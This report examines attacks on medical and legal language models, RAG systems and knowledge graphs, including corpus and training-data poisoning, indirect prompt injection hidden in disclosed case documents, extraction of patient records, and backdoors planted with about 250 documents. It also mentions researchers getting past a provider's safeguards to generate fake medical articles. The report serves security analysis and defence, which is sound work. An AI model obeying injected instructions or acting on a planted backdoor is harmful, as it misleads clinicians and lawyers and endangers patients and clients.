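# Attacks on medical and legal language models and knowledge-graph systems, and the defences against them

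## How these systems are built and where an attacker can reach them

A language model is a program that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Hospitals, law firms and courts use models that developers have specialised for medicine or law, either by training them further on texts from the field or by connecting them to a store of documents or facts. Attacks on these systems fall into three classes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants false or malicious content in what the system learns from or looks up. In an evasion attack, the attacker misleads the system with a crafted input while it is in use. In an extraction attack, the attacker uses queries to recover private records, stored facts or a working copy of the model.

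Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on the system's design, and one example question shows how the designs differ. A pharmacist asks whether a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, can also take ibuprofen, a common painkiller. The correct answer is that the patient should generally avoid the combination because it raises the risk of bleeding.

### Further training on domain text

Developers build a general model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes these stages for one well-known model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example answers written by people. Reinforcement learning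 then shifts the model towards answers that human raters prefer.

A hospital or its supplier usually takes a finished model and fine-tunes it further on clinical guidelines, notes or examination questions. Suppose this material includes several sentences warning against ibuprofen for patients on warfarin. At each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make that text more probable. When a pharmacist later asks about combining the two drugs, the model receives only the question and uses its weights to generate an answer. It does not retrieve a document, so the pharmacist has no source to check, and correcting a wrong fact means changing the weights again.

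### Retrieval from a corpus

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights alone and supplies facts along with each question. The system prepares in advance. It splits its corpus, the collection of documents it may draw on, into passages, and an embedding model *f* converts each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question *q* arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and scores every passage *p* by the inner product of the two embeddings:

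score(*q*, *p*) = *f*(*q*)ᵀ*f*(*p*) = *f*₁(*q*)*f*₁(*p*) + *f*₂(*q*)*f*₂(*p*) + … + *f*ₙ(*q*)*f*ₙ(*p*)

The *K* passages with the highest scores enter the prompt, the text that the language model receives.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If the pharmacist's question has the embedding (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), a passage on warfarin and painkillers at (0.8, 0.5, 0.0) scores 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.92. A passage on ibuprofen doses for children at (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.53, and one on hospital parking at (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) scores 0.13. With *K* = 2, the model receives the two highest-scoring passages, the question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and writes its answer from them.

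The score measures similarity of meaning, not truth. A passage claiming that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together would score about as well as the correct one, because it is about the same drugs and question.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used three medical corpora in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*: a set of textbooks (about 126,000 documents), the clinical reference StatPearls (about 301,000) and a random 2 million of the 23 million abstracts in PubMed, the public index of biomedical research. They tried three retrievers, one for general text, one for scientific text and one for biomedicine. Retrieval is appealing because it can improve accuracy. They cite a medical benchmark in which it raised accuracy by up to 18% over models that answered without documents.

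### Retrieval from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a first entity, a relation and a second entity, such as (warfarin, interacts with, ibuprofen). Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, write the graph as *G* = (*E*, *R*, *T*), where *E* is the set of entities, *R* the set of relations and *T* the set of triples. Professional curators maintain some graphs, such as the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, while the public can edit others, such as Wikidata.

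Retrieval now selects a small piece of the graph, *G*_q, instead of passages. For the pharmacist's question, the system finds the entities "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" and gathers triples around them. If the graph doesn't link the two directly, a path may still connect them, because ibuprofen belongs to the class of anti-inflammatory painkillers and that class interacts with warfarin. Some retrievers pick triples by comparing embeddings, much as in ordinary RAG. Others have a language model propose a chain of relations that would answer the question, then search the graph for facts that fit the chain. The system adds the selected triples to the prompt as lines of text, along with the question, and the language model uses them to write an answer. The pharmacist can inspect the path, which makes the design attractive where users must justify a conclusion.

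GraphRAG builds its own graph from documents. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in two phases. During indexing, the system cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts the entities in each chunk, the relations between them and a short description of each. A clustering algorithm then groups closely connected entities into communities, with smaller communities nested in larger ones, and the system stores a summary of each community. Warfarin, ibuprofen and other drugs that affect bleeding might form one community.

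The system answers questions using either local or global retrieval. For the pharmacist's question, it uses local retrieval. The retriever compares the question with the descriptions of entities, then adds the best-matching entities, their relations, the summaries of their communities and the original chunks to the prompt. It favours relations whose entities have many other connections. For a broad question, such as which drug combinations cause the most trouble across the whole collection, the system uses global retrieval, which works from the community summaries.

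Zhao and colleagues note that many writers also use "GraphRAG" for systems that retrieve from an existing graph such as Wikidata. The difference matters for security. To add a false triple to a curated graph, an attacker must get past its editors, but if the system builds its graph from a corpus, adding a document to that corpus may be enough.

### The points of attack

An attacker can reach these systems through six places: the training data, the weights, the document corpus, the knowledge graph, the user's input and the output. Developers collect much of the training data from the open web, where anyone can publish a page that wrongly recommends ibuprofen to patients on warfarin. A supplier can tamper with a model's weights before a hospital downloads it. In a RAG system, an attacker can add a document to the corpus. In a graph-based one, they can add a false triple, or a text from which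 the indexing model will extract one. An attack can also enter through the user's question or a referral letter uploaded with it. An attacker can learn from the output because every answer carries some information about the weights and the stored data behind it.

Poisoning alters the training data, the weights, the corpus or the graph. It mainly damages correctness, and the damage lasts, so everyone who later asks about a drug such as warfarin may get the same false content. Evasion alters the input, so it damages correctness for that input only and leaves the stored knowledge unchanged. Extraction uses input and output together and damages confidentiality, since answers that are all medically correct can still leak patient records. A backdoor needs access at two points, because the attacker trains a behaviour into the model and later supplies its trigger, such as an odd phrase.

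An attacker can also use any of these points to attack availability, preventing legitimate users from getting timely and usable answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that makes a model carry out a long task before it replies.

Attackers sometimes use extraction to prepare for the other two. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the model can study it at leisure and design stronger attacks than queries alone would allow.

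### Poisoning and indirect prompt injection

A document in the corpus can do harm in two ways. It can state something false, for instance that a new trial found warfarin and ibuprofen safe to take together. The model then answers from the retrieved passages, as its developers intended, and gives a wrong answer because the passage is wrong. The document can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a command to recommend a certain product. This is called indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in material that the user did not write, whereas in direct prompt injection it comes from the user.

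Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command.

A model that obeyed only its developer and its user, and treated every retrieved passage only as information, would be immune to injection but would still be misled by the false trial report. A defence that strips commands out of documents therefore does not stop this kind of poisoning. The distinction between injection and poisoning is less clear in practice, because one document can carry both a false claim and an instruction to prefer it, and because an injected instruction in a shared corpus persists just as a false fact does. An instruction in a letter that one user uploads for one question normally acts only on that occasion.

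### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A white-box attacker knows the internals of the system, including the weights and the training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere between the two. In an adaptive attack, the designer also knows which defence is in place. This is the fairest test of a defence, since a determined attacker will try to learn which one is being used.

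Published experiments use these labels loosely. Liang and colleagues describe a black-box attacker with little access, who can add text to the corpus but cannot see the existing documents or the graph, and must guess the relevant entities from the target questions. Zhao and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, although it can read the entire knowledge graph and add triples to it. It cannot see the system's answers. The attacker in Xian and colleagues' study can insert documents, query the retriever and view the embeddings, but cannot see the retriever's parameters. To judge whether a result applies to its own system, a hospital should therefore rely more on what the attacker could read and write than on the label.

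Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and Liang and colleagues define the rate over a set *X* of questions as

ASR = (number of questions in *X* with a wrong answer) / |*X*|

so that 180 wrong answers to 300 questions give 60%. In a targeted attack the answer must match the one that the attacker chose beforehand.

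The untargeted rate also counts questions that the system would have got wrong without an attack. If it would already have got 45 of the 300 wrong, the attack caused at most 135 of the 180 errors. Zhao and colleagues deal with this problem by fixing the false answers in advance and checking whether those particular answers appear. Xian and colleagues count an attack as successful when the planted document ranks among the top *K* results, with *K* = 2 in the main experiments, whatever the language model then writes. Their percentages therefore measure how often the planted document reaches the prompt, not how often the system gives wrong medical advice.

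### The NIST and OWASP classifications

Vassilev and colleagues divide their taxonomy between predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, and generative AI, which produces text or images. For both, they sort attacks by whether the attacker targets availability, integrity (their word for correctness) or privacy. For generative systems they add misuse, where an attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. They list evasion only under predictive AI, so the category fits a program that sorts scans or claims better than a chatbot that answers questions. They also class poisoning a RAG corpus as indirect prompt injection, since both require control over material that the model will retrieve. That grouping is sensible for someone deciding who may write to the corpus, but it doesn't distinguish planting false information from planting instructions for the model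 to follow.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks ten risks for applications that use language models. In the current edition, from August 2026, prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure second, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). The ninth category covers RAG pipelines and the databases that hold embeddings, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SecureLayer7, a security company, includes unvalidated documents that poison retrieval in its description of the 2025 edition, *What are vector and embedding weaknesses?* Copying a model falls under "unbounded consumption" because the attacker needs many queries.

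| What the attacker does | NIST entry, 2025 (NISTAML number) | OWASP category, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants false text or a backdoor in training data | Data, targeted or backdoor poisoning (.013, .024, .023) | Data and model poisoning |
| Supplies a tampered model | Model poisoning (.051) | Supply chain; data and model poisoning |
| Adds a false document to a corpus | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
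| Adds a false triple to a knowledge graph | None of its own | None of its own |
| Hides instructions in a document | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Prompt injection |
| Types malicious instructions as the user | Prompt injection (.018) | Prompt injection |
| Alters an input to mislead a classifier | Evasion (.022), predictive AI only | None of its own |
| Recovers private records | Data extraction (.038) | Sensitive information disclosure |
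| Copies the model through queries | Model extraction (.031) | Unbounded consumption |

A separate OWASP project does name evasion: OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists it beside prompt injection, data extraction and model exfiltration.

The OWASP ranks are weak evidence of how often each attack occurs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the document, reports that three quarters of the weight came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from 7,714 recorded incidents. Both it and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) report that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams stopping most attempts before they reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident count would also be low if such attacks were rare.

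## What makes medical and legal systems attractive and exposed targets

A threat model is a better guide than incident counts to the risk at a particular hospital or law firm, because it sets out who can write to the system's sources, who can query it, what an attacker would gain and what the victim would lose. The table compares two typical systems. A hospital's clinical assistant answers staff questions from medical literature and patient records. A document assistant at a law firm or court searches and summarises case files and drafts text from them.

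| | Hospital's clinical assistant | Law firm's or court's document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to what it reads | Authors of indexed papers; patients; other hospitals that send notes; staff who enter data | Opposing parties; witnesses and experts; clients; staff |
| Who can query it | Clinicians and other staff; patients, if it has a public chatbot | Lawyers, judges and staff; the public, if a court puts a chatbot on its website |
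| What an attacker gains | Sales of a drug, lower insurance payouts, harm to a rival or a group of patients, private records | An advantage in the case, or sight of the other side's advice and strategy |
| What the victim loses | Patients' health and privacy, and trust in the hospital | The client's case and secrets; for a court, a fair hearing |

### The hospital's clinical assistant

Xian and colleagues justify their attack on medical retrieval partly by pointing out that PubMed is open to the public. However, the public can only read PubMed and cannot edit it as they can Wikipedia. To plant an abstract there, an attacker generally has to publish an article in a journal that PubMed indexes, which takes time and leaves an author's name on record. Planting text is easier if a hospital also indexes web pages.

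Patient records are easier to reach. Xian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could enter a fake patient's details into an existing database. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point to imported notes and external documents, either of which could carry instructions to an assistant connected to the record. Patients also contribute text through portal messages and, where the hospital uses an AI scribe to turn consultations into notes, through what they tell the doctor. An attacker could also use the software around the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* lists middleware, plug-ins and retrieval systems, any of which could add text without the user knowing.

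Staff have more access than outsiders. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) considers an insider who can add data as part of the job but cannot touch the model's code, the training servers or the deployed system. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who document care in the patient record have this kind of access. Building the model in-house does not remove the risk, because the same people supply the data. A hospital is also likely to have fewer security specialists than a large vendor.

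A hospital may not know which AI assistants can read its records. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and 28% of the organisations already used them regularly. An attacker who takes control of an agent with broad access could distort its answers and also take harmful actions, such as changing a doctor's orders. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the problem, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

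Abtahi and colleagues suggest several possible attackers. An insurer might want triage that reduces claims, a drug company might want an assistant that favours its products, and an ideological group might want worse care for people it dislikes. These motives are plausible, but they document no case of anyone attacking a clinical model for these reasons.

### The law firm's or court's document assistant

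A law firm's AI assistant reads documents from people who want the firm's client to lose. In litigation, each side has to give the other relevant documents, a process called disclosure or, in the United States, discovery. The firm has to review what it receives, so it cannot block the sender as it might with a suspicious email. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* relays a warning from Judge Scott Schlegel that an opponent could hide instructions to AI tools in disclosed documents, a witness statement or an expert report. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells a legal assistant that it presents as safe from the attack, but at least one litigant, in Connecticut, has already hidden such instructions in a court filing.

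False statements are harder to deal with than hidden instructions because they are a normal part of a case file, where each party gives its own conflicting account. An assistant can mistakenly present the claimant's allegations as established fact even when nobody is attacking it. An opponent could exploit that weakness by repeating a disputed claim across many documents, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary advocacy.

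Opponents have one reason not to manipulate their filings. A filing carries the name of the party that submitted it, and a court can punish that party if someone discovers the manipulation. A person who plants a false web page for a legal research tool to find runs much less risk.

An opposing party normally cannot query a law firm's assistant, so extraction is more of a danger from inside the firm. Firms often have to keep one client's documents from lawyers who act for another. If the assistant searches the whole document store without checking permissions, an ordinary question can return a passage the lawyer has no right to see. A court's public chatbot is exposed to more possible attackers, but they can extract little if it has access only to public information.

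### Why the exposure is hard to remove

Letting a medical assistant read only text that trusted people have checked would be the simplest remedy, but it would remove much of the benefit of retrieval, which is access to a large and current literature. A law firm cannot restrict its assistant this way, because the documents it most needs to examine come from the other side.

An attacker also has to plant text that matches what users will ask, and medical questions are fairly predictable. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, then planted documents aimed at them. With a general-text retriever and the PubMed corpus, the planted documents reached the top two results for about 92% of the questions. In the main medical tests, the rate was still around 80% in most cases after GPT-4 reworded the questions, so an attacker doesn't need the exact wording.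 The experiment didn't compare the attacker's guesses with questions from a hospital's logs, which would test more directly how predictable clinicians' questions are.

An attacker needs less false text to outnumber the correct passages on a rare fact. Suppose a corpus holds forty correct passages on warfarin and ibuprofen but only two on an interaction between a new drug and an uncommon one. Three false passages added on the common pair would be 3 of 43, or 7%. Three added on the rare pair would be 3 of 5, or 60%, and a system that retrieves five passages could give the model all three. The same imbalance occurs in a legal file when one letter is the only evidence of when someone signed a contract. These percentages don't measure how often the model would accept the false version.

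Leaked records raise a different problem because nobody can make them private again. A hospital cannot replace a patient's diagnosis the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. Bettelheim describes a 2024 leak in Ontario that involved no attack. An automatic note-taker, Otter, joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions about seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

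Privacy rules can add to the exposure. Goh and colleagues note that they often lead hospitals to run open models on their own machines, so that patient data stays inside. The hospital then depends on model files from a public site such as Hugging Face, and someone may have altered those files. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law also makes poisoning harder to detect. To find a group of fake patients who all describe the same scripted symptoms, a hospital has to compare many people's records, and most hospitals avoid large-scale comparisons for fear of breaking the rules. Abtahi and colleagues accept that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, both allow such analysis under certain conditions. The law still makes this monitoring slower and more expensive.

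Time pressure probably increases the exposure, because a doctor in an emergency department or a lawyer facing a filing deadline has less opportunity to open the source behind an answer. Abtahi and colleagues describe a similar scenario, which they present as speculative, in which intensive-care beds are short, the hospital has no time to audit its triage system, and people might blame bad outcomes on the crisis. Whether experts notice manipulated answers is a separate empirical question, discussed with the defences that rely on human checking.

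### Measured attacks and argued scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues wrote the most detailed recent review of poisoning in health systems, but they drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and carried out no attacks of their own, so the review is weaker evidence than it may seem. Their main finding is that 100 to 500 poisoned training samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of samples matters more than their share of the training data.

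Those figures come from laboratory experiments, mostly on non-medical data. The review labels one group of results "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but those experiments fine-tuned models on standard language datasets. The results it assigns to radiology and pathology come largely from variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday images, along with some medical datasets. The results for hospital scheduling come from simulations. None of the language models had more than 13 billion parameters, while hospitals increasingly use models many times larger. The review acknowledges that the findings may not carry over.

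Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios, which are arguments about what could happen. They give five of them medium confidence and three low confidence. In one of the medium-confidence scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a million-image archive so that a retrained model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, someone corrupts a medical model at the vendor, and 50 to 200 institutions receive it.

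In one scenario from the review by Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. An AI scribe records them accurately, and the false histories enter the data on which the hospital later retrains its models. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, based on payments of $100 to $400 per person, and call this a relatively low barrier. Their estimate leaves out the difficulty of keeping hundreds of recruits quiet for more than a year. The scenario has no precedent, and they give it low confidence.

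The review's detection times are expert estimates too. It suggests that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but that poisoning in an organ-allocation system might take 3 to 5 years to find because transplant numbers are small and outcomes take years to appear. The reasoning is sensible, but the figures are not based on detection times measured at any hospital.

Goh and colleagues' article is a viewpoint with no new measurements either. Its warning about imported clinical notes, for example, extrapolates from an earlier study in which researchers hid instructions in web pages and emails. An assistant that reads notes the same way would probably have the same weakness, but the success rate of attacks on a working hospital system could be very different.

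### Whether these systems are "especially vulnerable"

Writers often call medical and legal systems especially vulnerable, which can mean that attacks on them succeed more often or that successful attacks do more damage. The evidence for the two claims is very different.

An experiment can show that attacks succeed more often on specialised systems only if it also runs the same attack on a general one. Xian and colleagues tested their attack on 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, question set and planted information, and the planted document reached the top two results in 58% to 100% of cases. In a smaller test on Australian legal questions, the range was 78% to 92%. These rates are high, but without a matching test on everyday questions they do not show that medical or legal systems are more vulnerable.

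The study also compared three retrievers. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, planted documents reached the top two results at least 95% of the time with all three. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, with textbooks as the corpus, the rate was 60% to 64% for the general-text retriever and 93% to 99% for the biomedical one. Xian and colleagues conclude that the retrievers are similarly vulnerable overall. At the least, specialising the retriever in medicine gave no consistent protection.

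Tests on GraphRAG come closer to a like-for-like comparison of fields because they cover both medical and other collections. This report gives their rates where it describes those attacks. Most of the poisoning studies that Abtahi and colleagues review used general data, so they suggest that medical models share a weakness with other models, but not that medical models are more vulnerable.

The case for greater damage is stronger, although it rests more on what is at stake than on measured losses. A wrong answer about warfarin can do far more harm than one about a film, because it can cause a serious bleed. A system that has to accept documents from an opponent will also probably face more attacks, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Medical and legal systems are therefore more exposed, and attacks on them can do more harm, but the published evidence doesn't establish that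 a given attack is more likely to work on them.

### Duties in the United States

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle their data to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. Extracting records through an assistant threatens confidentiality, and planting false notes in a patient's chart threatens integrity. HIPAA has little bearing on a false journal article, because the article alters nobody's record. If a doctor relies on that article and harms a patient, the dispute is more likely to be about negligence. A hospital that discovers a breach of unsecured records must notify the affected patients within 60 days, and must also promptly notify the federal health department if the breach involves 500 or more people. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, though state law may.

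The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and an assistant that only drafts notes may not count as one. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the design and marketing of AI devices, but it was still a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final and covers plans in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will change a model and test the changes. These plans matter for poisoning because each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to introduce bad data. Abtahi and colleagues object that the FDA's approach concentrates on gradual loss of performance, and want mandatory tests against deliberate attack.

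Lawyers' duties come from professional rules and the law of evidence. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association applied its existing ethics rules to generative AI. A lawyer must understand a tool's limits and check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. The lawyer must also get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from user input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities discipline lawyers under their own rules. Its reasoning is still relevant to poisoning, because a lawyer who submits a false statement without checking it cannot simply blame the opponent who planted it.

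Legal professional privilege, known in the United States as attorney-client privilege, protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Disclosing these communications to an outsider can end the protection. In US federal proceedings, an accidental disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A firm that connected an assistant to every client's files without access controls could struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. Even if the court upholds the privilege and excludes the communication, the opponent may already know what the lawyer advised.

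### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with these attacks more directly. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, according to *Article 15* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

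Article 15's wording fits attacks on training better than attacks on retrieval. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, and a false document in a RAG corpus is not training data. The general duty to resist interference probably still covers such a document, which might also count as an input designed to cause a mistake. It is similarly unclear whether Article 15 covers an opponent in litigation, who has permission to file a document but not to manipulate the court's software with it. Article 15 also does not specify which tests a provider must run.

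An AI system can be classed as high-risk by two routes, one of which covers AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. Many medical devices meet both conditions. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the directly regulated group, but the final compromise kept them in.

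For courts, the classification depends on what the assistant does. AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a system as high-risk if it drafts judgments for a judge or selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case. It excludes a system that searches the evidence and assembles a chronology, on the ground that such a system organises material without evaluating it. This exclusion is awkward for security, because the evidence tool is the one that reads documents from hostile parties, and a chronology that omits a key letter could mislead a judge. A law firm's own assistant also falls outside the category, which covers judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution.

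None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the date for court systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

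The Act applies to systems already in use when those dates arrive only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older assistant indefinitely without meeting Article 15, provided that its design does not change significantly.

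## False facts and backdoors planted in the model's training

An attacker who wants a model to give wrong answers from memory has to change its weights. They can publish false text where developers collect pre-training data, add bad examples to a fine-tuning set, or edit the weights of a finished model and distribute the altered copy.

### False medical articles in web text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. They first sorted its parts by whether an outsider could have planted misinformation there, rating web crawls, GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable, and PubMed, patents and FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions, as stable. PubMed supplied most mentions of medical concepts, but a significant share came from Common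 Crawl, a collection of pages from the open web, so an attacker could plant medical misinformation in the training data without publishing in a journal.

The team chose terms from general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, attacking some and keeping others as controls. For each attacked term, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 5,000 fake research articles, averaging 600 tokens each, that gave advice contrary to accepted medicine. They bypassed the OpenAI safeguards that should have blocked this without any systematic effort, and generating 50,000 articles cost them less than $100.

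The team then trained models from scratch, including seven with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens for six of these models and none for the seventh. Models with 4 billion parameters were trained on 104.7 billion tokens. In further experiments with vaccine misinformation, the team lowered the share to 0.001%, the smallest at which it found a significant rise in harmful answers.

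These models continue text and were not trained to follow instructions, so the team gave them the start of a sentence about a medical term, such as its risks or treatment, and let them finish it. Reviewers judged the potential harm of hundreds of these completions from clean and poisoned models. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the finding that harmful content rose by 4.8% when vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted news report, gives the share of harmful answers as over 7% at that level and over 10% with ten times as much misinformation.

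Several of the vaccine openings were about dangers or side effects, which invites misinformation, and even a clean model gives some harmful answers. Those rates therefore do not mean that 7% of all the model's medical answers would be harmful.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Most of these are multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to rate the listed answers. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions across all of medicine, so few can involve any one attacked term, and the planted falsehood may not be among the answer options. A model can therefore score well and still write dangerous falsehoods about vaccines.

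### A share of the corpus or a number of documents

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, which the team supplied with 2,000 articles at a cost of $5. They estimated that supplying the same share of the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used to train LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. These prices cover only the writing. The attacker would also have to host the pages, get a crawler to collect them and get them past the developer's filters.

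The LLaMA 2 estimate is based on the assumption that an attacker must poison the same share of a larger corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption for a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to train a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

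They added 100, 250 or 500 such documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of clean text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Including variations in the amount of clean data and three repeats of each set-up, they trained 72 models.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity shows how improbable a text is, token by token:

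perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each token given those before it. Gibberish scores higher than fluent text, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The estimated risk depends heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training corpus or a fixed number of documents. If it needs a share *s* of a corpus of *T* tokens, and each document has *L* tokens, the attacker needs *n* = *sT*/*L* documents, which grows with the corpus. If it needs a fixed number, *n* stays the same and the share shrinks as the corpus grows. For the fixed share, the table uses 500 tokens per article, as in the LLaMA 2 estimate. For the fixed number, it uses 1,680 tokens per document, the average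 in Souly and colleagues' study. Neither team trained a model on a corpus as large as those in the last two rows.

| Corpus | Articles needed for a 0.001% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 240 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 5,200 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 40,000 | 0.00002% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 200,000 | 0.000004% |

The largest models are the hardest to poison if an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. But if 250 documents are enough whatever the model's size, the largest models may be the easiest to poison, because their training data covers more of the web and so offers more places to plant those documents.

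Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model saw. Packing many poisoned samples into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

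The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor may not be enough to teach a model that vaccines are dangerous. A backdoor's trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data teaches the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about vaccines, however, is contradicted by true statements in the corpus, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. This is a reason to expect the poisoned share of the corpus to matter more for false facts than for backdoors. Alber and colleagues' published estimates don't settle the point, because they increase the number of poisoned articles with the size of the corpus instead of testing a fixed number at several sizes.

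A false fact can reach anyone who asks an ordinary question about the subject, while a backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger. The backdoor is much harder to find by testing, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. A backdoor that produces gibberish would mostly damage availability, since a doctor would notice the gibberish at once.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

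In fine-tuning, too, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared a fine-tuning attack with a prompt attack on medical tasks. They used GPT-4 summaries of 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston. For each patient, the model had to suggest drugs, recommend diagnostic tests and say whether to give a COVID-19 vaccine. The attacker wanted it to prescribe ibuprofen together with warfarin, order unnecessary scans and advise against the vaccine.

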